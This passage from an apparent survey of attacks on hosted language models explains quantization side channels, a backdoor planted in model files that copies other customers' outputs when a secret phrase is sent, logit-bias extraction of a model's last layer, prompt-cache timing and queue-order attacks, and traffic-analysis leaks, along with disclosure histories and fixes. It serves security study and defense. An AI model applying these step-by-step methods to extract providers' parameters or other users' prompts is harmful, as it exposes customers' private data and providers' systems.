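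| SGLang | One variant of its FP8 quantization | Optional |

Per-tensor scaling is the default only after an operator turns on the setting. Many alternatives in the same programs are safe, including SGLang's usual 8-bit modes and vLLM's mode for pre-quantized models.

These alternatives use per-token scaling, which calculates a separate α from each token's activations. Each token belongs to one customer, so the victim's activations no longer affect how the attacker's are rounded. Static scales also prevent the leak, because the operator sets them before any customer sends a request.

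Fixing a leak that comes from sharing often means giving up some of the savings, but switching to per-token scaling usually doesn't. Per-token scaling is generally more accurate, because one unusually large activation no longer makes the rounding coarser for every other token. It can also be faster on modern graphics processors. A per-tensor scale requires finding a single maximum and minimum across the processor's separate parts, while per-token scales let those parts work independently.

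The survey's vLLM entry is too broad. It matches the documentation, which describes "a dynamic per-tensor scale" for this mode. But vLLM source code from before the paper uses per-token scaling in the model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication, wherever the processor supports a particular set of Nvidia routines. According to a comment in the code, this improves performance. The exception applies to Nvidia's Ada and Hopper processors, according to vLLM's newer documentation page, *Online Quantization*. The older page lists the same two generations as officially supported for 8-bit weights and activations. On AMD processors, per-token scaling was a separate option, which vLLM's *PTPC-FP8* (2025) recommended for its accuracy.

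Many vLLM operators on common Nvidia hardware were therefore already at least partly protected. The protection is incomplete for mixture-of-experts models. In vLLM source code from June 2026, their expert layers still use a per-tensor scale when activations are quantized dynamically, unless the model's parameters are quantized in blocks. Foerster and colleagues did not test a mixture-of-experts model, so it is unclear how much an attacker could recover from those layers alone.

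### What hinders the attack in production

The paper's introduction calls the attacks "practical", while its abstract says only that the leak allows recovery "in theory". The abstract's description fits the evidence better. Foerster and colleagues did not attack a live service, and they note in their discussion of deployment that identical requests don't always return identical numbers, which is a serious obstacle.

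To illustrate this, they sent "Hello my name is" to a Llama model 20 times through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to various providers. They used the same provider each time and set the temperature, which controls randomness in choosing tokens, to zero. The log probabilities for the first three tokens of the reply still varied.

One suggested cause is that different machines and software versions perform the same calculation slightly differently. Another is that a provider may apply its own rules for choosing tokens, even when a customer has asked for the most likely token, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

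This variation is a problem for an attack that requires agreement to within one millionth. If the attacker's computer rounds differently from the provider's, the correct token may not match. Accepting looser matches would let in more wrong tokens, and one wrong token makes the context wrong for every later guess. Averaging would reduce random noise, but the attacker normally sees the victim's reply only once. The paper doesn't measure how large the leak is relative to the noise, so it's unclear whether better measurement could make the attack work.

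### A leak that somebody plants

The attack by Küchler and colleagues avoids noise because the attacker plants a copying mechanism in the model before deployment. A secret phrase in the attacker's request activates the mechanism, which can steal another customer's output or replace it with the attacker's.

The copying involves no guessing and always works once the mechanism is active. In one model with more than 4,000 operations, the mechanism added 19 operations and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Copying outputs doesn't reveal what the victim asked, so a third version steers the model into repeating the victim's question before it answers. This succeeded in at least 88% of tests on each of three models when the researchers chose the best layer to alter.

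The obstacle is getting the altered model into service. Küchler and colleagues think review procedures may deter a rogue employee at a leading AI company. They see the main risk as third parties who convert popular models to other formats and upload them to public sites. Even a successful attacker couldn't choose the victim, because the provider decides which requests share a batch. *Quantamination* needs no tampering, but it depends on the provider's configuration and on a very faint signal.

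When Küchler and colleagues ran their leak-detection program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, it proved that 361 kept customers' data separate and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from an operation in the ONNX format that calculates one quantization scale for the whole batch. The researchers described the leak as "potentially difficult to exploit" and did not develop an attack. About a year later, *Quantamination*, which Shumailov also co-wrote, showed how an attacker might use the same kind of leak to recover text.

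### The maintainers and the defaults

The 2024 attack had no obvious recipient for a private warning, but *Quantamination* names four frameworks and the settings at fault, which made the frameworks' maintainers the obvious people to warn. The paper mentions no notice to them, and no security advisory or reply from them appears to be public. The International Conference on Machine Learning included the paper in its 2026 program.

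After a private notice, maintainers could have changed a default or added a warning to the documentation. They wouldn't have needed to invent a fix, because several of the programs already supported per-token scaling. Operators who had chosen the per-tensor setting for its speed or convenience might then have learned of the risk from their software's maintainers rather than from a research paper.

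There was less reason to delay disclosure than there would be for a flaw attackers could already use. The ONNX leak had been public since 2025, and noise and batch placement still made the published attack difficult. Open-source maintainers can't update other people's servers, so operators needed to hear about the problem in any case. The paper gives them enough information to check their configuration and switch to a safer one.

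There is no sign that the paper led to a change in vLLM. The per-token exception for Nvidia processors came earlier, and in October 2026 the documentation gave performance as the reason for it. The same page still offered per-tensor FP8 and did not warn that this setting could leak data between customers, so an operator reading it would have had no security reason to avoid the setting.

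## Extracting the last layer of a commercial language model

The attacks on mixture-of-experts routing and shared quantization target other customers' text, and both depend on how the provider has set up its service. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the model itself. Their attack worked on OpenAI's live service with the access any paying customer had, and it recovered the complete last layer of two models for less than $20. It was not yet a practical threat because the layer had no immediate practical use that the researchers could see.

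Before this attack, people generally copied a commercial model through its public interface by training a new model to imitate its answers, which gives only an approximation. Researchers had recovered exact parameters only from small, simple networks. They usually did so by feeding in arbitrary numbers, which isn't possible with a language model that accepts only tokens. The team had itself dismissed exact extraction as impractical.

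### Why a model's answers reveal its width

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication. For a prompt p, the earlier layers produce a list of h numbers called the hidden state, g(p). The last layer is a table of parameters, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

z = W · g(p)

The number h is the model's hidden width, which is much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 logits, but a few thousand numbers determine all of them.

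Here is an invented model with four tokens and a width of 2. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, so the third answer adds nothing new. The same is true of any further prompt, because every hidden state in this model is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the collected table is the number of answers that are not combinations of earlier ones. The attacker keeps adding prompts until the rank stops growing, and the final rank is h.

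In a real model, rounding errors prevent any answer from being an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where the variation drops to almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues checked this on Pythia-1.4B, a freely available model with a width of 2,048. The number of substantial directions grew with each new prompt and leveled off after slightly more than 2,048 answers. The variation dropped most steeply after direction 2,047, one short of the width, because the model's normalization step removes one dimension.

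The attack's estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation also recovers W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker gets the layer in an unknown coordinate system. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two versions, however many answers they collect.

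### Getting logits from a service that hides them

The team knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before it calculates the probabilities. Developers use this to encourage or suppress particular words.

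An attacker can use a large bias to lift four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the token that would have come first anyway. Since log probabilities preserve the differences between logits, the attacker subtracts one log probability from another and then takes off the bias:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here y is a returned log probability, B is the bias, i is one of the chosen tokens and R is the token that would have come first without the bias. Suppose the attacker adds 10 to a rare token's logit, and the service returns log probabilities of −0.31 for that token and −1.31 for R. The difference is 1, and subtracting the bias gives −9, so the rare token's original logit is 9 below R's. The attack needs only these differences, because the attacker can treat one token's logit as zero for every prompt.

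Each request reveals four logits, so reading a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt. Finding the width takes far fewer requests than reading the whole vocabulary for every prompt, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens for each of slightly more than h prompts. For a width of 2,048, that is about 4.2 million logits, or just over a million very short requests.

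The attack also works without log probabilities. The attacker adjusts the biases until a chosen token only just becomes the most likely token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request when log probabilities were available.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

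Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial models they could get advance permission to attack. They name Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but give no extraction results for it.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
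| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. According to one sentence in the paper, the full extraction also worked on all five models, but according to the results table, it was not attempted on the last three, to protect their parameters. For ada and babbage, the team aligned the coordinate systems, compared the extracted layers with the real ones, and found a typical error of at most about 0.0007.

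### What the layer was worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it has 32,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. An attacker who extracts it still lacks all the layers that produce the hidden state and can't run the model without them.

The width is more informative, because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters. OpenAI had declined to publish the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so a rival might have paid $200 for a hint about the size of one of its models. Carlini and colleagues also thought the layer might help with other attacks but did not test this. They left open whether exact extraction was a greater threat than imitation.

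An attacker who imitates a model gets something usable. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies of two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Collecting the training data cost an estimated $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. The larger copy of Cohere's model slightly outperformed the original on one pair of search tests, averaging 71.8 against 71.1, but scored 47.1 against the original's 52.8 on a broader collection. A user might accept that lower score to get a free search model, but nobody has found a comparable use for a stolen last layer.

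The result mattered to researchers mainly because nobody had extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model before. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

### From private notice to publication

The team had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial services. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a working demonstration in November and sent private notices in December to every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant worked there.

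The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models. Afterward they checked the results with the company and deleted all the data from the attack. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, but they published the widths of the other three, which OpenAI had since retired. The team was unusually well placed to arrange this, since most members worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI.

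After the customary 90-day disclosure period, Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. These restrictions made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. The paper came out later in March.

OpenAI became more exposed in December 2023, the month the notices went out. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it added log probabilities to its main chat interface on December 15. The changelog has no entry for the March restriction, so developers had to work out for themselves what had changed.

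### A second team finds the same flaw

In their impact statement, Carlini and colleagues defend publication partly by arguing that the vulnerability "exists whether or not we report on it". That is true of any flaw, and it supports privately notifying the provider as much as publishing a paper. Their stronger argument is that malicious actors would probably have found such a simple attack anyway. As evidence, they cite another team that discovered it at about the same time.

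Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same fact about the last layer and the same combination of logit bias and log probabilities. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024, during the embargo and before OpenAI's fix. If they had published immediately, the attack would have become public while OpenAI's service was still vulnerable.

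Finlayson and colleagues also published an estimate of the model's width, the kind of number that OpenAI wanted to keep private. The variation in their data dropped between directions 4,600 and 4,650. Developers usually choose a power of two for the width, and faulty answers can only push the measurement up, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096. From that width, they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token.

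Withholding the number still gave OpenAI some protection. Finlayson and colleagues had guessed their figure from noisy data, and they had tested a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo than Carlini and colleagues, whose withheld widths OpenAI had confirmed as exact. But anyone could now get a rough idea of the model's size from a public paper.

The rediscovery is good evidence that withholding this attack would not have kept it secret for long. Both teams built on published work. Researchers had described the limit on a model's outputs in 2018, and a 2023 paper had shown how to recover hidden probabilities using logit bias. Once a popular service offered both settings, a specialist could combine these results into an attack, and two groups did so within months of each other.

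Finlayson and colleagues' discovery is weaker evidence about whether malicious actors would have found the flaw. Finlayson and colleagues were academics in the same field, with the same literature and the same incentive to publish a surprising result. A criminal would have had less reason to look, and so less chance of finding the flaw first, because the layer was worth so little. Its low value also reduced the harm that publication could do.

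The two teams disagreed about whether anyone should fix it. Finlayson and colleagues called it a feature, because customers could use it to check on a provider, and concluded that providers had no need to change their services. Each model's logits lie in their own h-dimensional space, which works as a signature. If the answers change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes completely, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The test could also expose a company secretly selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its license.

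### What the fix cost customers

Developers had legitimate reasons to combine the two settings. Someone using a model to answer multiple-choice questions could add a large bias to the tokens A to E so that the service returned a log probability for each option. After the change, one developer wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer affected the log probabilities. The developer had been using the bias to keep particular tokens in the top five, and asked for a workaround.

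OpenAI partly made up for the loss by returning the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five, as a user noted in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Twenty is enough for many multiple-choice questions, but not when the model ranks one of the options below twentieth. That user dated the change to about March 4, and another participant traced it to the extraction paper.

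The restriction protects the layer by making it more expensive to extract. For a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the space of possible answers would cost about $500 with log probabilities and $16,000 with an older method that doesn't use them. An attacker would have to pay this only once. Anyone with the map, including someone who obtained a published copy, could then work out a complete set of probabilities from a small sample of it.

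Carlini and colleagues considered several other defenses, and most of them would also have cost customers something.

| Defense | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Developers lose a way to steer or constrain the model's wording |
| Let customers only ban tokens | Developers can no longer encourage particular tokens |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | The provider has to track requests across all customers, which raises privacy concerns |
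| Add random noise to the logits | The model may become less useful |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | The attacker gets the wrong width, but the service remains open to queries |

Noise also protects the layer better than it protects the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct width when the noise was as large as the logits.

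Anthropic did not need a fix in 2024 because it had never offered logit bias. Its customers had gone without the feature all along.

### What the major services reveal in 2026

Log probabilities have since become harder to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them unless they have turned off the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore don't provide log probabilities. OpenAI still offers logit bias, with the same range of −100 to 100, on some models in its older chat interface.

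Google has offered log probabilities and later withdrawn them for some models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and recommended them for building more reliable applications. In 2026, developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests that had been working suddenly returned errors, including one developer who had been using log probabilities in a text classifier. When J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, the reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log probabilities for Gemini 3 models.

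Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who use Claude through OpenAI's software, lists log probabilities and logit bias as settings the service ignores.

Neither OpenAI's documentation nor the reply on Google's forum gives extraction as the reason for these limits, so it would be a mistake to credit them to the 2024 attack. Providers may have other reasons to return less. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest logits of a model that reads images can reveal details of an image unrelated to the question. A service that shows these logits to users may disclose information its owner thought was hidden.

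### Whether anyone has gone past the last layer

Carlini and colleagues hoped others would extend the attack, though they doubted it could be done directly. Nobody appears to have extended it on a commercial model. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey of attacks on hosted models, still uses the 2024 result as its example of exact extraction.

After stealing the last layer, an attacker can work backward from the logits to the hidden states, which are the output of the layer below, again in an unknown coordinate system. But that layer contains a nonlinear step, so its outputs are no longer linear combinations of one another, and counting independent directions doesn't reveal its parameters.

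Khilar argues that some parameters in lower layers can be impossible to recover through queries, whatever the technique. In a toy model, inputs to the lower layer varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. The parameters that handled the other 56 directions never affected an answer, so no number of queries could recover 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix.

This rules out an exact copy of that matrix but not a working one, because someone who wants to reproduce the model's behavior doesn't need parameters that never affect it. The toy model was also very small, and Khilar leaves open whether a similar result holds for realistic models.

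The closest progress in the other direction is theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the parameters of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, using only queries. It analyzes a simplified setting, and according to its impact statement, the work has no immediate implications.

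## Detecting other users' prompts through cache timing

Prompt caching lets a service answer faster when a request begins with the same text as a recent one. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast answer that another recently sent the same text. In autumn 2024, researchers found such sharing at seven commercial providers. Anyone with an account could test a guess about what others had sent, but reading a prompt the attacker couldn't guess was much harder.

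### What a fast answer reveals

A cache hit, in which the server reuses stored computation for the opening of a prompt, can cut the time to first token by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a guess at another user's prompt, limiting the reply to one token, and timing it to infer whether the text was cached. Someone watching the network can also learn from reply timing, but this attack requires only an account.

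A personal blog post from April 2026, *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, describes a small demonstration. A simulated victim repeatedly sent a 619-token set of application instructions to a vLLM server on a rented GPU. The attacker then tried five candidate texts, padded to about the same length because longer prompts take longer to process. The correct text took 76 milliseconds, while the other four took 133 to 136. The post offers its tool as a way to test managed providers, but all its measurements come from this server and the author's laptop, so they confirm the mechanism without showing a leak at any company.

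The attacker learns only whether somebody recently sent a text the attacker already has. A company could still use this to check whether a leaked set of instructions is genuine, or whether anyone is processing a particular confidential document. The attacker doesn't learn who sent the text, but may be able to guess if few customers share the cache.

### Auditing 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated which commercial services shared their caches. The work began as Gu's senior project at Stanford, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. The researchers used their own accounts as both victim and attacker, so they never probed for a real customer's text.

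Each test compared 250 response times from likely cache misses with 250 from likely cache hits. To produce a likely miss, the researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. To produce a likely hit, they sent such a prompt up to 25 times from the victim account, then sent it from the attacker account with the last 250 letters replaced. They used a new prompt for every measurement and mixed the two kinds of measurement in random order.

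If the service doesn't cache, both groups of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the groups:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of a group's requests that the service answered within time t. If it answered 70% of the likely hits within 300 milliseconds but only 20% of the likely misses, D is at least 0.5. With 250 response times in each group, the probability of a gap of D or more arising by chance is roughly exp(−250·D²). The researchers required a probability below 10⁻⁸, so D had to be at least about 0.27, or slightly more after they corrected for running several tests.

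The tests first used one account in both roles, then two users in the same organization, and finally users in different organizations. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache between organizations.

| Provider | Model tested | Widest sharing found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | Between organizations | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | Between organizations | 0.84 |
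| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | Between organizations | 0.77 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | Between organizations | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | Between organizations | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | Between organizations | 0.90 |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | Between organizations | 1.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Within an organization | 0.84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | Within an organization | 0.79 |

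Average precision measures how well a single response time separates hits from misses. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. Because an attacker gets only one clean measurement of a real prompt, average precision is a better guide to the danger than the 10⁻⁸ threshold. Replicate's perfect score comes from processing times that the service returned, which exclude network delay. The other scores come from times measured on the researchers' computer.

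When OpenAI announced prompt caching in October 2024, it stated that organizations did not share caches. The audit supported this for GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI's embedding model shared a cache across organizations. Customers could learn this only by testing, which cost less than $10 for each of the chat models.

### Why reading an unknown prompt is harder

The attacker's guess has to match the cached prompt from the first token, and the match ends at the first wrong word. Many services also cache only long prompts. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) encountered minimum lengths of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Applications often put long public instructions before the user's private text, which makes these minimums easier to meet. All 17 sets of instructions that the researchers collected from three coding tools were longer than 1,024 tokens.

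The entry must also still be in the cache. In 2024, OpenAI usually cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes without use. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers now describe keeping them for about five minutes to 24 hours.

Other customers' traffic adds noise to the timing measurements. Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic on their own vLLM server at a quarter and half of its capacity. In one run, a cache hit on a 1,024-token text changed the median time to first token by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. The attacker can't average out this noise by repeating the probe, because the first probe puts the text in the cache and later probes would hit that entry.

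In principle, an attacker could recover a prompt one token at a time by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that lengthens the match. But when Sun and Xiao's server was idle, a 1,024-token cache hit saved about 68 milliseconds, so one more matching token would save less than a tenth of a millisecond. vLLM also stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so a single correct token usually doesn't lengthen the match. Gu and colleagues did not manage to extract prompts from the services they audited.

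### Reconstructing a prompt from the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which replies come back, so the attacker doesn't have to measure tiny time differences. It targeted SGLang, a serving program that sorted waiting requests by how much of each one was already in the cache and served the longest match first. One extra matching token could therefore move a request ahead of many others, even though it saved almost no computation.

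Suppose the victim sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are". A language model on the attacker's computer predicts "a", "an" and "the" as candidates for the next word. The attacker sends a group of identical decoy prompts ending in an unlikely symbol, "Imagine you are %", then one prompt for each candidate, then more decoys.

The early decoys keep the server busy, so every other request waits. The early decoys also add their own text to the cache, so each waiting decoy then matches four tokens. "Imagine you are an" also matches four because of the victim's cache entry, so it keeps its place in the queue. The wrong candidates match only three and drop to the back.

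| Candidates | Order of replies |
|---|---|
| One is right | Early decoys, right candidate, later decoys, wrong candidates |
| None is right | Early decoys, later decoys, all candidates |

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama2-13B running on one graphics processor. Without background knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 prompts that began with an instruction, 120 of 153 role-playing prompts, and 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace. The paper's average success rate of 95% also includes partially recovered prompts.

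Recovering a prompt took about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, depending on the type of prompt, not counting decoys. The server processed up to 16 requests at a time, and the attacker needed more than 16 decoys on each side of the candidates, so every round took at least 34 decoys.

The attack took far fewer guesses when the attacker knew part of the prompt. An attacker who knew the template of a health prompt needed 60 guesses to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. In a history question, recovering the token "Frank" in "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

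The attacker had an ordinary user's access but knew the server's scheduling and cache-clearing rules. They also needed a local model that split text into the same tokens as the target model, and in the experiments the two models were the same. The service had to accept large bursts of requests and send them all to the graphics processor holding the victim's text. Wu and colleagues identify this last condition as the main difference between their local tests and a public cloud, where they did not try the attack.

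The victim's text also had to stay in memory until the attacker finished. The attack recovered much less text once the simulation had more than 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second. On a busier server, new text replaces the victim's sooner, unless the operator moves old entries to other storage instead of deleting them.

A change in SGLang has since made the original method less useful. Sun and Xiao report that version 0.5.16 serves requests in order of arrival by default, so a longer match no longer moves a request up the queue.

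### Sixty days' notice

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues sent their results to every provider where they had detected caching and gave them 60 days before publication. The paper appeared in February 2025. Gu and colleagues report that at least five providers had made changes by then, and that some had stopped sharing caches between organizations. The notified companies were known to be affected and could fix the problem centrally, which was not possible with expert-choice routing.

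*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, September 2024) had already described how shared caches expose prompts through timing, so the embargo mainly kept the list of affected services private. Anyone willing to spend a few dollars on each service could have compiled that list, but most potential attackers would have had to learn the method first. The delay also let several providers act before they were named.

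Later tests suggest that at least one of the repairs worked. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. Fireworks had shared its cache in the 2024 audit, though *CacheProbe* tested a different model from Fireworks.

Wu and colleagues reported PromptPeek to SGLang's developers and to OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. Of the three companies, only ByteDance, where three of the paper's authors worked, had acknowledged the problem by the time the paper was published. The researchers were still discussing changes with SGLang. Among other changes, they suggested moving a request forward only if its match was several tokens longer, which would force an attacker to guess several tokens at once.

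### Why the fix was cheap

A provider can stop the leak by including the customer's identity in the key under which it stores each cache entry. vLLM does this with a salt, an extra value mixed into the key of the prompt's first block. Each block's key depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every key. Two customers with different salts who send the same text therefore create separate entries, and neither can get a cache hit from the other's.

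Each customer still benefits from caching of their own repeated text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or an application's standing instructions. The provider loses only the savings from text that different customers have in common. Gu and colleagues concluded that this loss would be small. The April 2026 blog post argues that services with many customers get a meaningful part of their savings from this overlap, and that this is why providers have been slow to separate customers, but it gives no figures. The size of the loss depends on how often different customers send prompts with the same long opening.

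Hiding cache hits while still sharing the cache can add more delay than the cache saves. Even if a provider delays the fast reply, the server has done less work, so the requests waiting behind it finish sooner. Sun and Xiao surrounded a probe with their own short requests and counted how many processing steps the short requests took. On a server running at up to half capacity, they correctly detected a cached text in 732 of 733 trials and raised one false alarm in 782. On an idle server, random delays hid the signal only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time saved. Sun and Xiao recommend separating customers instead.

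### Resellers bring the leak back

By November 2026, commercial services had limited cache sharing to a single organization, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao, and Fireworks gave timing attacks as the reason. But many people use models through a relay, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards requests to many providers. A relay often sends its customers' requests through its own account, so the provider treats those customers as one and lets them share a cache.

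Attackers often no longer need to measure time, either. Providers discount cached tokens, by up to 95% at OpenAI, and many report how many tokens in each request came from the cache. In Fahey's tests of OpenAI with a single account, 250 pairs of timings did not reveal caching, but the reported token counts did.

Fahey found cache sharing between OpenRouter accounts at all three providers. The counts showed sharing in every test at Groq and in 4.8% of tests at OpenAI. Fireworks did not report counts in those tests, but the timings clearly showed sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers connected their own provider accounts to OpenRouter.

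Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem on November 14, 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access. The paper came out in May 2026.

The *KeyPooling* tests that August showed that the problem was still there. Sun and colleagues examined 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter using one pair of accounts. They counted a model as sharing its cache if a text that one account had just sent showed cached tokens for the other account, while an unrelated text showed none. They found sharing for 12 models and no sharing for one, got inconclusive results for 11, and left four untested.

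They also recovered an unknown phrase through a live relay. They had built the phrase from eight words, each chosen from four known options, so there were 65,536 possibilities. The attack identified all eight words in 258 requests, including the checks. It worked because that route's counts revealed each additional matching token, whereas some other routes reported counts only in blocks of 128. With a dictionary of 2,048 words, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. The researchers found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a live service. They gave several relays code names because disclosure was still under way.

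Relays can't separate their customers as easily as providers can. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and a relay can't simply buy more organizations. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own service but allows only 100 per organization. Separation is also more expensive for a relay, because many of its customers use the same coding tools and send the same long instructions. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, full separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added just 1.7 to 2.5%, but none of the providers they tested offered relays an enforced way to do this.

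## Inferring conversation topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network can learn about somebody else's conversation without a shared cache or batch, because the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets in a streamed reply depend on the reply's text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognize a chosen topic from these patterns. They reported the attack to providers across the industry, who disagreed about whether it needed fixing.

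### Why encrypted replies have a recognizable pattern

Chatbots use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. With the ciphers that AI services commonly choose, an encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant:

encrypted size = original size + C

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, written after an earlier attack, shows how packet lengths can reveal token lengths. A reply about Portugal began with a packet of length 95 containing "Port", followed by one of length 93 containing "ug". Subtracting 91 for the packaging leaves 4 and 2, the lengths of the two tokens. If the service had sent the whole reply at once, an eavesdropper would have learned only its total length.

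Some techniques that speed up inference make timing depend on the text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If the large model accepts the tokens, they arrive in a burst. If it rejects one, generation resumes from that point. Predictable text therefore arrives faster. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The original GPT-4 of June 2023 took equally long for both.

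### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

The attack that prompted Cloudflare's post was an attempt to recover the reply itself. A huge number of texts can share the same list of token lengths. Filling the blanks in "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun gives almost 800,000 sentences. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the possibilities with two language models. One predicted the opening sentence of a reply from its token lengths, and the other predicted each later sentence, using the previous prediction as context.

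They trained both models on replies from ChatGPT, which often reuses stock phrases. A model trained on general web text inferred the topic of only 5% of opening sentences, compared with 53% for the one trained on ChatGPT's replies.

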